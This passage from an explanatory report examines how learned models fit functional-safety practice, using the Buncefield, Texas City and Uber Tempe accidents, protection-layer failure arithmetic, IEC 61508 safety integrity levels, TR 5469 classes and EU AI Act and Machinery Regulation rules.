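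Comparing the expected and measured movement of fuel would have caught the frozen reading. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm about such a mismatch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that a discrepancy alarm was already available on the system, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912. Either way, the depot had no working check of this kind.

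More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the explosion. The fire engulfed over 20 tanks, burned for five days and polluted the groundwater. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The depot stood beside a large industrial estate, and the regulators thought the toll could have been higher if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday. Conrad (2008) reported that the chair of the official investigation board put the total cost at roughly £1 billion.

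The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it happened. The Competent Authority also found that the gauge's faults made the depot more dependent on the switch, but the switch was often out of action, which made the depot more dependent on the gauge.

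### Tempe: unstable labels and a missing backup

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, which is one of the best-documented fatal accidents involving the kind of component that developers normally build with machine learning.

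The car's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted where the object would go. Developers usually train such classifiers on labelled examples. The NTSB's evidence concerns what the software did, so the crash is evidence about a learned component only if Uber trained its classifier this way.

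The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the final seconds. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label changed to "other" at 5.2 seconds and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. It switched between the two several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, then became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane like ordinary traffic, and in both cases her predicted position was outside the car's path.

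At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted a bicycle in the next lane, the car was just under 50 metres away. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) stops in about 29 metres, or roughly 42 metres if the braking builds up no faster than Uber's design allowed. By this estimate, a correct prediction at that moment would still have left room to stop.

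The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would warn the operator and slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The classifier's labels were unstable, but Uber's engineers had chosen to have the software discard an object's earlier positions and delay braking. Because either a steadier classifier or software that kept those positions might have prevented the crash, it is poor evidence for blaming the learned classifier alone.

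Several backups were also missing. Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection Uber had not fully replaced. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The investigators called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber could have checked for such distraction on video from inside its cars, but rarely did.

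### Multiplying the protection layers

Process engineers estimate how often such a chain will run to its end by multiplying a rate by a series of probabilities. For an overfill with two protection layers, the formula is

accident rate = rate of causes × P(alarm fails) × P(trip fails).

Suppose something that could cause an overfill happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The alarm, including the operator's response, fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is then

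0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose a learned model estimates the level, and both the controller and the alarm use the estimate. An estimate that is too low also keeps the alarm from sounding, so the alarm's probability of failure is 1 for this cause. The accident rate is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times as high as before. If the model also makes such errors once a year instead of once a decade, the rate becomes 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one accident a century. This is 100 times the original rate, even though the trip has not changed.

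The model can still come out ahead in this calculation if it is accurate enough. If it caused a dangerous error only once a century, the rate would be 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same as before. It would have to cause dangerous errors a tenth as often as the old gauge just to make up for the lost alarm. If the alarm had its own sensor, the plant would keep the full benefit of the better model.

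The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several layers at once, and even a small chance of one can dominate the result. Suppose 5% of the causes in the original example also defeat both the alarm and the trip, while the other 95% leave them independent. The accident rate becomes

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0051 a year,

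about 51 times the original figure. Industrial standards grade trips by how rarely they may fail, but the best grade is no help if the trip receives the same wrong level.

Common-cause failure can come from shared maintenance as well as shared wiring. At Texas City, the transmitter and the second alarm were separate devices with different faults, but the same maintenance organisation had let both deteriorate, and leaking isolation valves had prevented technicians from repairing either while the unit was running. A diagram of the instruments would have shown two layers of protection, although neither was working.

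Estimates of how often a cause occurs can also be badly wrong. The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 times a year. Most of these failures posed no immediate danger because the tank was not close to full. But an analyst who assumed one dangerous gauge failure per decade would have needed a good reason to think that only about 1 in 500 failures was dangerous.

### What learned models may add

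Conventional instruments can give wrong readings that look right, as happened at Texas City. Learned models may do so more often, since their outputs look the same on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. The labels in Tempe were also plausible. "Bicycle" reasonably described a woman pushing one, and the harm came from what the software then predicted. These errors are documented, but the three investigations cannot establish how often they occur in industrial plants.

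Learned models may also make protection layers less independent in ways that are harder to see. At Buncefield, several alarms depended on one gauge, which can be found by tracing the wires. A soft sensor might combine ten temperatures, pressures and flows, some of which also feed alarms. Two models with separate sensors might still fail together if both were trained on an archive that contained no startups. This last possibility is an inference, because none of the three accidents involved two learned models in separate layers.

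A company that installs one model at many plants could also introduce the same error at all of them at once. Suppose 50 plants share a model that underestimates tank levels after a software update, and their alarms use the same estimate. Each plant then depends on its trip to prevent an overflow. If each trip fails 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the chance of at least one overflow is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This scenario is also inferred. The closest documented example is that Uber's other Volvos ran the same system as the car in Tempe, though the NTSB's findings concern a single crash. Hardware can share flaws too, since every switch of the Buncefield design had a test lever that could disable it. A software correction can at least reach every site quickly, provided that someone identifies the fault before the accidents occur.

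The evidence that people stop checking is strongest for Tempe, where investigators had video of the operator, and less clear for control rooms. The supervisors at Buncefield relied on alarms from a gauge they knew was unreliable, and one of them had asked for a backup switch. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for seven days in a row, and often had to watch several tanks on a single screen. They seem to have depended on the alarms more because of their workload than because they trusted them. At Texas City, the operator trusted the reading, but he had no working instrument to check it against.

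The claim that a reliable learned model would make plant operators less watchful is therefore an inference. If it did, the risk of an accident could rise substantially. In the original calculation, if operators failed to respond to half of all alarms instead of a tenth, the accident rate would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year, with every device working as before. A model that made frequent, obvious mistakes might keep operators more alert, but few plants would want a model that unreliable.

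### Why a clean record would prove little

None of these three accidents was a plant disaster caused by a learned model. Even if official records contained no such disaster, that would be weak evidence of safety, because few learned models have been used in ways that could cause one. Learned controllers are still rare in plants, and when a model only gives advice, preventing an accident is left to people and other devices.

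Suppose 100 plants used learned level estimates for five years, or 500 plant-years. If each had an accident rate of 0.001 a year, the expected number of accidents would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 61%. At a rate of 0.0001, that chance would be about 95%. Seeing no accidents would be likely in both cases, although one design is ten times as dangerous as the other. It would be strong evidence only against the worst design in the example, with a rate of 0.01, for which the chance of no accidents is below 1%.

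Near misses are more common than disasters and could reveal a problem sooner, but only if people record them. At Buncefield, one gauge failed 14 times in about three months, and none of the failures was entered in the defect log. At Texas City, nobody noticed during the night that the second alarm had failed to sound, so the failure went unreported. A model's error could go unrecorded in the same way. If a wrong estimate let the level in a tank rise too high and an automatic shutdown prevented an overfill, the log might list the high level and the successful shutdown but not the estimate.

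Finding the cause of an accident can also be harder with a learned model. The CSB could remove the Texas City transmitter and test it in three liquids of different densities. In Tempe, Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data, so investigators could see how the system's labels changed. A plant that retrains its model every month would have to keep both the old version and the inputs it received. Without them, investigators might find that the estimate was wrong but not why, and the accident could be recorded as an instrument fault or an operator's mistake.

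## What functional safety standards require of software

The overfill calculations assumed that a trip fails 1 time in 100. A plant has to justify such a figure, normally under one of two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, to design and certify devices such as safety controllers. Plant owners and engineering firms use IEC 61511, the version for refineries, chemical works and other process plants, to combine those devices into a working trip.

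IEC 61508 grew out of doubts about software. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, and that many engineers questioned whether a program belonged in a safety system. They could follow relay wiring, but a program was harder to check, could contain an undetected fault for years and was easy to change. They also had no accepted method for developing such software. The first edition of the standard, published in 1998, was meant to provide one.

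### From a hazard to a working trip

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from first concept to dismantling, and hazard analysis is one of the early ones. For the fuel tank, a team of specialists would combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. "More level" means an overfill, and the team would then identify its causes, such as a gauge that reads low, and its consequences. The company compares the estimated accident rate with the highest rate it will tolerate. According to Lundteigen, a common limit in the offshore industry for losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, is once in 10,000 years, and the tank example can use the same figure.

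If the rate is too high, engineers divide the necessary reduction among several safeguards. Some may be mechanical, like a relief valve. Others are safety functions, which are actions that bring the plant to a safe state when a given hazard arises. The tank's safety function is to shut off the flow when the level reaches 19.92 metres. The sensor, controller and valve carry out this function and must together meet the reliability target.

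According to Lundteigen, analysts may assume that the ordinary control system reduces the accident rate by a factor of ten at most, and not at all if the control system itself caused the problem. A soft sensor in a control loop normally counts as part of this system, so its developers don't have to follow the safety software rules unless someone relies on it for a larger reduction.

Engineers next write a safety requirements specification, which gives the trip point, the response time, the safe state and the interval between tests. Designers choose the devices and decide how many redundant devices the function needs. Reviewers check the result of each step against the requirements for that step, and an independent team assesses the system before start-up and periodically afterwards, for instance every five years. Once the plant is running, technicians test the trip and record its failures,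 and engineers use those records to recalculate its reliability. Any change to the system needs a review first, and even a new trip point can require the engineers to return to the hazard analysis.

### The four safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail. If the plant needs the function less than once a year on average, the limit applies to its probability of failure on demand. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the limit applies to the number of dangerous failures per hour.

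| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly limit for a SIL 3 function in continuous use is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 1,140 years. Many railway signalling functions reach SIL 4, but some industries exclude that level because they consider it unrealistic.

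In the tank example, something that could cause an overfill happened 0.1 times a year and the alarm failed 1 time in 10. To keep accidents to 0.0001 a year, the trip's probability of failure on demand can be at most

0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01.

This limit is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen advises choosing the stricter level in such cases, so the trip needs SIL 2. Suppose a learned model supplies the level estimate to both the controller and the alarm. The alarm then no longer counts as independent protection, and the limit falls to 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. By the same rule, the trip now needs SIL 3, even though the model isn't part of it.

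If the model also made a dangerous error once a year, the trip would move to the right-hand column. A demand would then soon follow any failure of the trip, so the trip's failure rate has to stay below the tolerated accident rate of 0.0001 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 3.

### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out or breaks at unpredictable times. Engineers call this random failure, and they can estimate its rate from records of similar devices. Suppose a trip fails unnoticed at a rate of λ a year and technicians test it every τ years. A failure then goes undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about

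λτ / 2.

With one such failure a century and one test a year, this gives 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Testing only every three years raises it to 0.015, which is SIL 1. More frequent testing shortens the time that a broken trip goes unrepaired, though it doesn't make the hardware more reliable.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or use, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The transmitter at Texas City is an example, because its calibration would have been wrong whenever the liquid was hot. Software faults are always systematic. A program doesn't wear out, so any fault is present from the start and in every copy. Repeating a test the program has already passed won't reveal the fault, and a second controller running the same program will fail in the same way at the same time.

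IEC 61508 largely leaves software faults out of the calculation of failure probability, because nobody can look up a failure rate for an undiscovered mistake. Instead, it requires developers to use methods that prevent or expose mistakes, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels (SILs).

A learned model's errors are systematic failures, although chance plays a part in producing them. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, unlike conventional ones. Once developers have fixed a soft sensor's parameters, however, it gives the same estimate whenever it receives the same readings. If three copies vote on the level using the same readings, they will therefore agree even when the estimate is wrong.

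### How a learned model fares against each requirement

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has tables that grade techniques for each SIL. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why. Lundteigen names four properties in Part 3 that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Some individual requirements cause much more trouble than others.

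The standards require developers to specify completely what the software must do. For a conventional trip, they might write that the program must close the inlet valve within half a second when two of three sensors read 19.92 metres or more. They can specify a learned model's response time and safe state in the same way, and set a target for its accuracy. But they can't write down the correct output for every input, so the model doesn't meet this requirement for the function it performs. Lundteigen points out that the training data take the place of this missing part of the specification. If the data contain no startups, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the documents.

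**Traceability to code.** In a conventional program, an assessor can trace the valve requirement through the design to particular lines of code, and trace each line back to its requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and engineers generally can't identify which parameters determine its response to a high level, so they can't meet this requirement either. Developers can instead trace each requirement to the training records and tests that represent it, which may expose missing data but won't explain a particular estimate.

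**Restricted languages.** At every SIL, the standard highly recommends languages whose compilers can catch many mistakes, and developers are supposed to avoid features that are hard to check, such as pointers and recursion. A trained network can easily meet these restrictions, since it consists mostly of multiplications and additions. ABB forbids loops in structured text, a common industrial language, on one of its safety controllers, but a developer could still write out a network with ten inputs, 20 intermediate units and one output as 220 separate multiplications. Meeting the restrictions achieves little, because they are meant to keep a program's logic readable and a network's logic is in its learned weights. The standard also calls for certified development tools. The most important tool for a learned model is the training program, and nobody can compare its output with a readable original.

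Coverage testing requires testers to run every branch of a safety program and, at higher SILs, to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. For a rule such as "close the valve if the level is high or the sensor has failed", a few tests are enough. The model's 220 multiplications may contain no branches at all, so a single test can run every line, which meets the requirement as written but is almost worthless. Testers can try to cover the network's internal states instead, but 20 intermediate units that can each be on or off have about a million (2²⁰) combinations. A more useful substitute is to cover the operating domain, with tests for each product, season and operating mode, though this depends on someone having listed the right conditions.

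A learned model can meet the requirement for independent assessment. Assessors who had no part in the project spot-check the main documents and question the staff, and they can spot-check training records and ask about them too. They can also test the model on data its developers have never seen. However, it is difficult to decide what should count as a pass. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) regards it as an open question how to verify and validate learned components in safety-critical systems. Assessors can confirm that a team followed its procedure, but they have no settled standard for judging whether the procedure was good enough.

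Functional safety standards require software to respond to abnormal inputs in a defined way. For example, a specification might require an invalid pressure signal to put the plant in a safe state. A few lines of code in front of the model can do this by rejecting missing or impossible values, so the system can meet the requirement even if the model can't. These checks won't catch a level gauge that reads half a metre low. That error also affects a conventional high-level trip, but engineers can work out in advance that the trip will act when the level is half a metre above the setpoint, and they can add a second sensor. If a model combines ten readings, the effect of one drifting sensor may depend on the other nine, which would make it harder to work out in advance.

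The standards also require changes to software to be controlled. A model that stays fixed after approval can meet this requirement, but one that keeps learning in service can meet it only if the plant reviews every update. A programmer who corrects one rule can often show that the others are unaffected. Retraining, however, may change every number in the model, so tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. According to IEC (2026), the next edition of Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. For a retrained model, this would mean repeating all of them.

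### Artificial intelligence in the current and next editions

The current edition of Part 3, from 2010, includes artificial intelligence in its tables. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the tables are neutral on AI for SIL 1 and list it as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Lundteigen goes further and states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The difference matters mainly at SIL 1. Above that level, a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify it, and for a learned model this would mean demonstrating the four properties that Lundteigen considers hard to achieve. The tank's trip is at SIL 2, so it would need this justification.

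Part 7, a guide to techniques, is more favorable to AI. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels, which are separate routes to the same safety action that use different technology. For example, a learned model might monitor the tank alongside a conventional level switch and stop the flow early, as long as it couldn't prevent the switch from acting.

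The third edition is nearly finished. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition will no longer treat AI as a single technique. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of Part 1, which refers to three classes of software technology, based on how far existing methods can establish their safety. The standard will apply to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification written for AI. The scope does not extend the standard to class III. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a SIL 2 computer running a model that has no SIL, so buyers will need to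 read certificates carefully.

Process plants may wait longer for new rules. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 text of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment.

### Does a good process mean a low failure rate?

Critics of SILs object that following a development process doesn't measure how reliable the resulting program is. If a supplier calls a program SIL 3 because its developers used the methods listed for SIL 3, the claim is close to circular. The methods are sensible, but the tables don't include figures for how much each one lowers the probability of failure. Two teams could follow the same rules and produce programs that differ tenfold in reliability, without any sign of the difference in their paperwork.

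Lundteigen's defence is that failure probabilities also have weaknesses. They omit some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well tests work. They also give engineers little practical guidance. A SIL comes with a list of measures to take, but nobody can derive a choice of programming language from a target failure probability of 0.005. Even for hardware, the standard doesn't rely on calculated figures alone, and sets a minimum number of spare devices whatever the calculation shows. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 function needs a second pressure transmitter even though 85% of the first one's failures would be safe or detected.

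Manufacturers can also use operating experience as evidence. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a device needs 30 million hours of use in at least ten different applications. A thousand devices would accumulate those hours in 3.4 years. A learned model installed at 50 plants would take 68 years, and a software upgrade could invalidate the earlier record.

This defence is reasonable for conventional programs, because people can read them and the required methods help them find mistakes. It is much weaker for a learned model, whose logic stays obscure however disciplined its developers are. A learned model does have a measured error rate, which the critics want. But a SIL limits failures on demand, and demands arise when the plant is already in trouble and its data are least like the training data. If real overfills are rare enough in the test data, a model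 can miss every one and still have a very low error rate.

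## How rules are being extended to learned models

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were written for programs that people can read. Since 2023, standards bodies, the European Union and several security agencies have published documents that deal more directly with learned models, but not all of them are binding. Manufacturers must obey laws, and they follow standards because a law, a customer or an insurer expects it. Guidance is only advice, and drafts can still change.

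### Usage levels and technology classes

The newer standards build on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which most engineers call TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level, which describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far existing methods can establish that the AI is safe.

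Level A1 is for AI inside a safety system that can make the system's decisions, for instance to close the inlet valve of a fuel tank. At A2 the AI is inside the system but makes no decisions, and might only check the level sensors for faults. Levels B1 and B2 make a similar distinction about automated decisions for AI that engineers use during development, such as a design tool. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs a safety shutdown. At level D engineers have separated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function at all.

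Developers can build and review Class I technology with the existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but developers can find additional methods for the rest. No adequate methods are known for Class III. The level and the class together determine which rules a developer can use.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
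| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Under this scheme, a learned model may perform a safety function if it is in Class I, or in Class II with extra evidence. At every level except D, the model must also stop learning before it enters service.

The class depends largely on whether people can understand the model's parameters. A model whose parameters were found by an algorithm can still be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. A linear soft sensor with three inputs might qualify, because engineers can compare its coefficients with the physics of the process. A neural network usually has too many parameters for this. The software libraries that do its arithmetic can be in Class I, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

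Most neural networks, then, fall into Class II or Class III, and the report gives a procedure for deciding which rather than a fixed test. Developers consider three stages: collecting the data, learning from them and producing outputs. For each stage, they list desirable properties, choose methods to achieve them and derive acceptance criteria. They make these choices case by case, so two competent teams could put the same network in different classes.

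The usage level can be just as debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate, conventional emergency shutdown performs the safety function. The researchers place the model at level D, which would allow them to update it in service. But if operators use its forecasts to deal with leaks early, the plant will need its emergency shutdown less often, and a misleading forecast could cause the plant to need it more often. This closely resembles the report's example of level C, where the model would have to stay fixed and belong to Class I or II.

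Engineers can build safeguards around a model they can't trust by itself. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three designs from a late draft of TR 5469. In the first, a conventional backup takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may perform worse than the model, or do nothing if that is safe. In the second, a supervisor restricts the model to actions within safe limits. A supervisor that capped the flow into the example tank at 1,200 cubic metres an hour would have rejected the advice to double it, however confident the model was.

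If designers know neither a safe backup nor safe limits, they can have several models vote. Egawa and Mariani recommend that the models differ in their development teams, training data, sensors and type of AI, so that they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Models trained on the same plant's archives would still share any gap in those archives, such as missing records of startups.

### The unfinished successor

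ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements as well as advice. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, and it will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

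The next edition of IEC 61508 will rely on TS 22440 for Class II software. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of Class II models will have to wait for the specification or work from a draft.

### The AI Act and critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in service, they must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

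Article 15 doesn't specify a set of disturbances or a permitted loss of accuracy, so nobody can test a soft sensor against the article alone. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone the high-risk rules, and legislators gave the late standards as one reason.

AI for critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and petrol depots are not on this list. A model at a depot like Buncefield is not high-risk simply because the depot is dangerous, though it could be high-risk as part of a product covered by EU safety law.

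The July amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or quality control, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a water company might buy a model that adjusts the chlorine dose to save chemicals. Its purpose is commercial, but it would probably count as a safety component because a large overdose could harm customers.

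The amended definition doesn't settle whether a company may count its other safeguards. If an independent analyser always shuts off the chlorine before the dose becomes harmful, the company could argue that a model failure endangers nobody. A regulator could reply that the analyser is needed only because the model can fail dangerously. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may resolve such cases in its guidelines on high-risk classification, which Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes as still in draft.

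The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems that are already on the market by the relevant date don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold, so a supplier who installs one pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those at a municipal water works, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

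The amendments leave unclear whether retraining a learned model counts as a significant design change. If it does, a supplier who corrects a drifting model will lose the exemption, which gives suppliers an incentive to leave such models alone. If it doesn't, a supplier could replace every parameter of an exempt model without having to meet Article 15.

### Machines that learn

Factory machines come under a separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Under this law, software that a company sells separately can be a safety component.

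Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but for six categories they must use an independent body. The European Parliament lists two that involve machine learning: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

The regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must enable software that performs a safety function to record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. They must also prevent the machine from changing its own settings in ways that could be hazardous, including while it is learning. A machine may therefore keep learning within safe limits, whereas TR 5469 would allow this only at level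 D.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear, and the regulation's 38 definitions don't include the term. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that even a model that stops learning before sale is self-evolving, because it evolved during training. By that reading, almost every learned safety component needs an independent assessment. A narrower reading, which covers only models that keep changing, seems more natural, because the category already specifies machine learning and "self-evolving" would add nothing if it described every learned model. A manufacturer who relies on the narrower reading still takes a legal risk, because a court or regulator could disagree.

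Since the July amendments, most of the AI Act, including Article 15, no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, which could be 18 months, manufacturers will have to meet the regulation's general safety rules but no separate robustness requirement for AI.

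The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, and a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment. Therefore, if a frozen model does not count as "self-evolving" and no other rule calls for an independent assessment, its manufacturer may never have to meet the new robustness requirements.

### Security agencies, railways and aviation

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is non-binding advice to plant operators. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. In this respect it is stricter than TR 5469, which could allow a Class II model to make safety decisions alone. Automatic trips exist because people may not react in time, so a plant that always kept a person in the loop could not use a learned model as a trip, though it could still use one to raise alarms.

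Railway companies take a similar position. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. Its main argument is that models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, while the strictest railway functions are allowed less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

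These figures are in different units, so the comparison also depends on how often the function is needed. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and its camera model misses 1% of obstacles. The rate of dangerous failures is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 4. To meet that limit, the model could miss no more than 1 obstacle in 100,000. On this assumption the Alstom team's conclusion holds easily, even for a model at the top of their accuracy range.

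The team also doubts that explanations of complex models are reliable enough for safety work, because they only approximate how the model reached its answer. For now, the team trusts only models that people can understand directly, such as linear regressions and small decision trees. These are the models most likely to be in Class I, so the team's position is roughly that railway safety functions should stay in the first column of the TR 5469 table.

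Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider aviation more advanced and say its engineers are already putting AI into safety-critical systems under explicit requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 with detailed guidance on AI that makes decisions automatically under human oversight. It supplements the usual software development process with a second one, in which developers check the data, the training and the finished model separately.

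EASA also commissioned a two-year study of how to carry out these checks. Airbus Protect and two other organisations did the research, and their report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), does not commit the agency. It examines three uses of machine learning. One model transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. Another detects dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third helps drones avoid collisions.

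The collision-avoidance model is the closest to a safety function, but developers can compare it with a complete specification because its task is to reproduce existing tables that give the right output for each listed input. Hardly any plant has such tables for its soft sensors or inspection cameras.

For the other two uses, developers have to show that their data represent real conditions well enough. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect this and tested a range of methods and tools. None of the tools isolated even a few of the factors, and the results always needed expert interpretation. The researchers concluded that no single method or tool was enough. Aviation is therefore ahead mainly in specifying what developers have to demonstrate, while how they can demonstrate it is still partly a research question.

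### A camera that guards a press

Suppose a worker feeds metal sheets into a press by hand. The usual safeguard is a light barrier, which stops the press when something interrupts its beams. Because the sheets can also interrupt the beams, the manufacturer wants to replace the barrier with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands.

The accuracy it needs is daunting. If a hand enters the danger zone at the wrong moment once in every eight-hour shift, and the model misses 1 hand in 1,000, the rate of dangerous failures is

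(1/8) × 0.001 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

This is 12.5 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the model could miss at most 8 hands in a million. The misses would also tend to cluster. If the factory bought gloves in a colour absent from the training data, the model might miss the same worker's hands all day.

The documents give the manufacturer different answers about whether the camera may guard the press alone.

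| Document | Kind | May the camera guard the press alone? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Standard | "Not recommended" at SIL 2 and above |
| TR 5469 | Guidance | Only if the network is in Class II |
| TS 22440 | Draft | Not settled |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding law from 20 January 2027 | Possibly, with an independent assessment if the model is self-evolving |
| AI Act | Binding law, in stages | Article 15 does not apply directly |
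| CISA and partner agencies | Guidance | They advise limiting such uses |

Machine builders often use IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 instead of IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021) describes these two as the most important machine-control standards and says both derive from IEC 61508. With either one, the basic difficulty would still be showing that the network recognises nearly every hand.

Because the network would stop the press by itself, its usage level is A1. To place it in Class II, the manufacturer would first have to define the operating domain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe how experts did this for a camera that inspects welds. The experts set limits on image brightness, allowed the image to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way, and allowed the part to be up to 5 millimetres out of place. The press manufacturer could copy those limits for the camera, but hands are harder to specify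 than welds because they may be gloved, bandaged, greasy, half hidden by a sheet or missing a finger.

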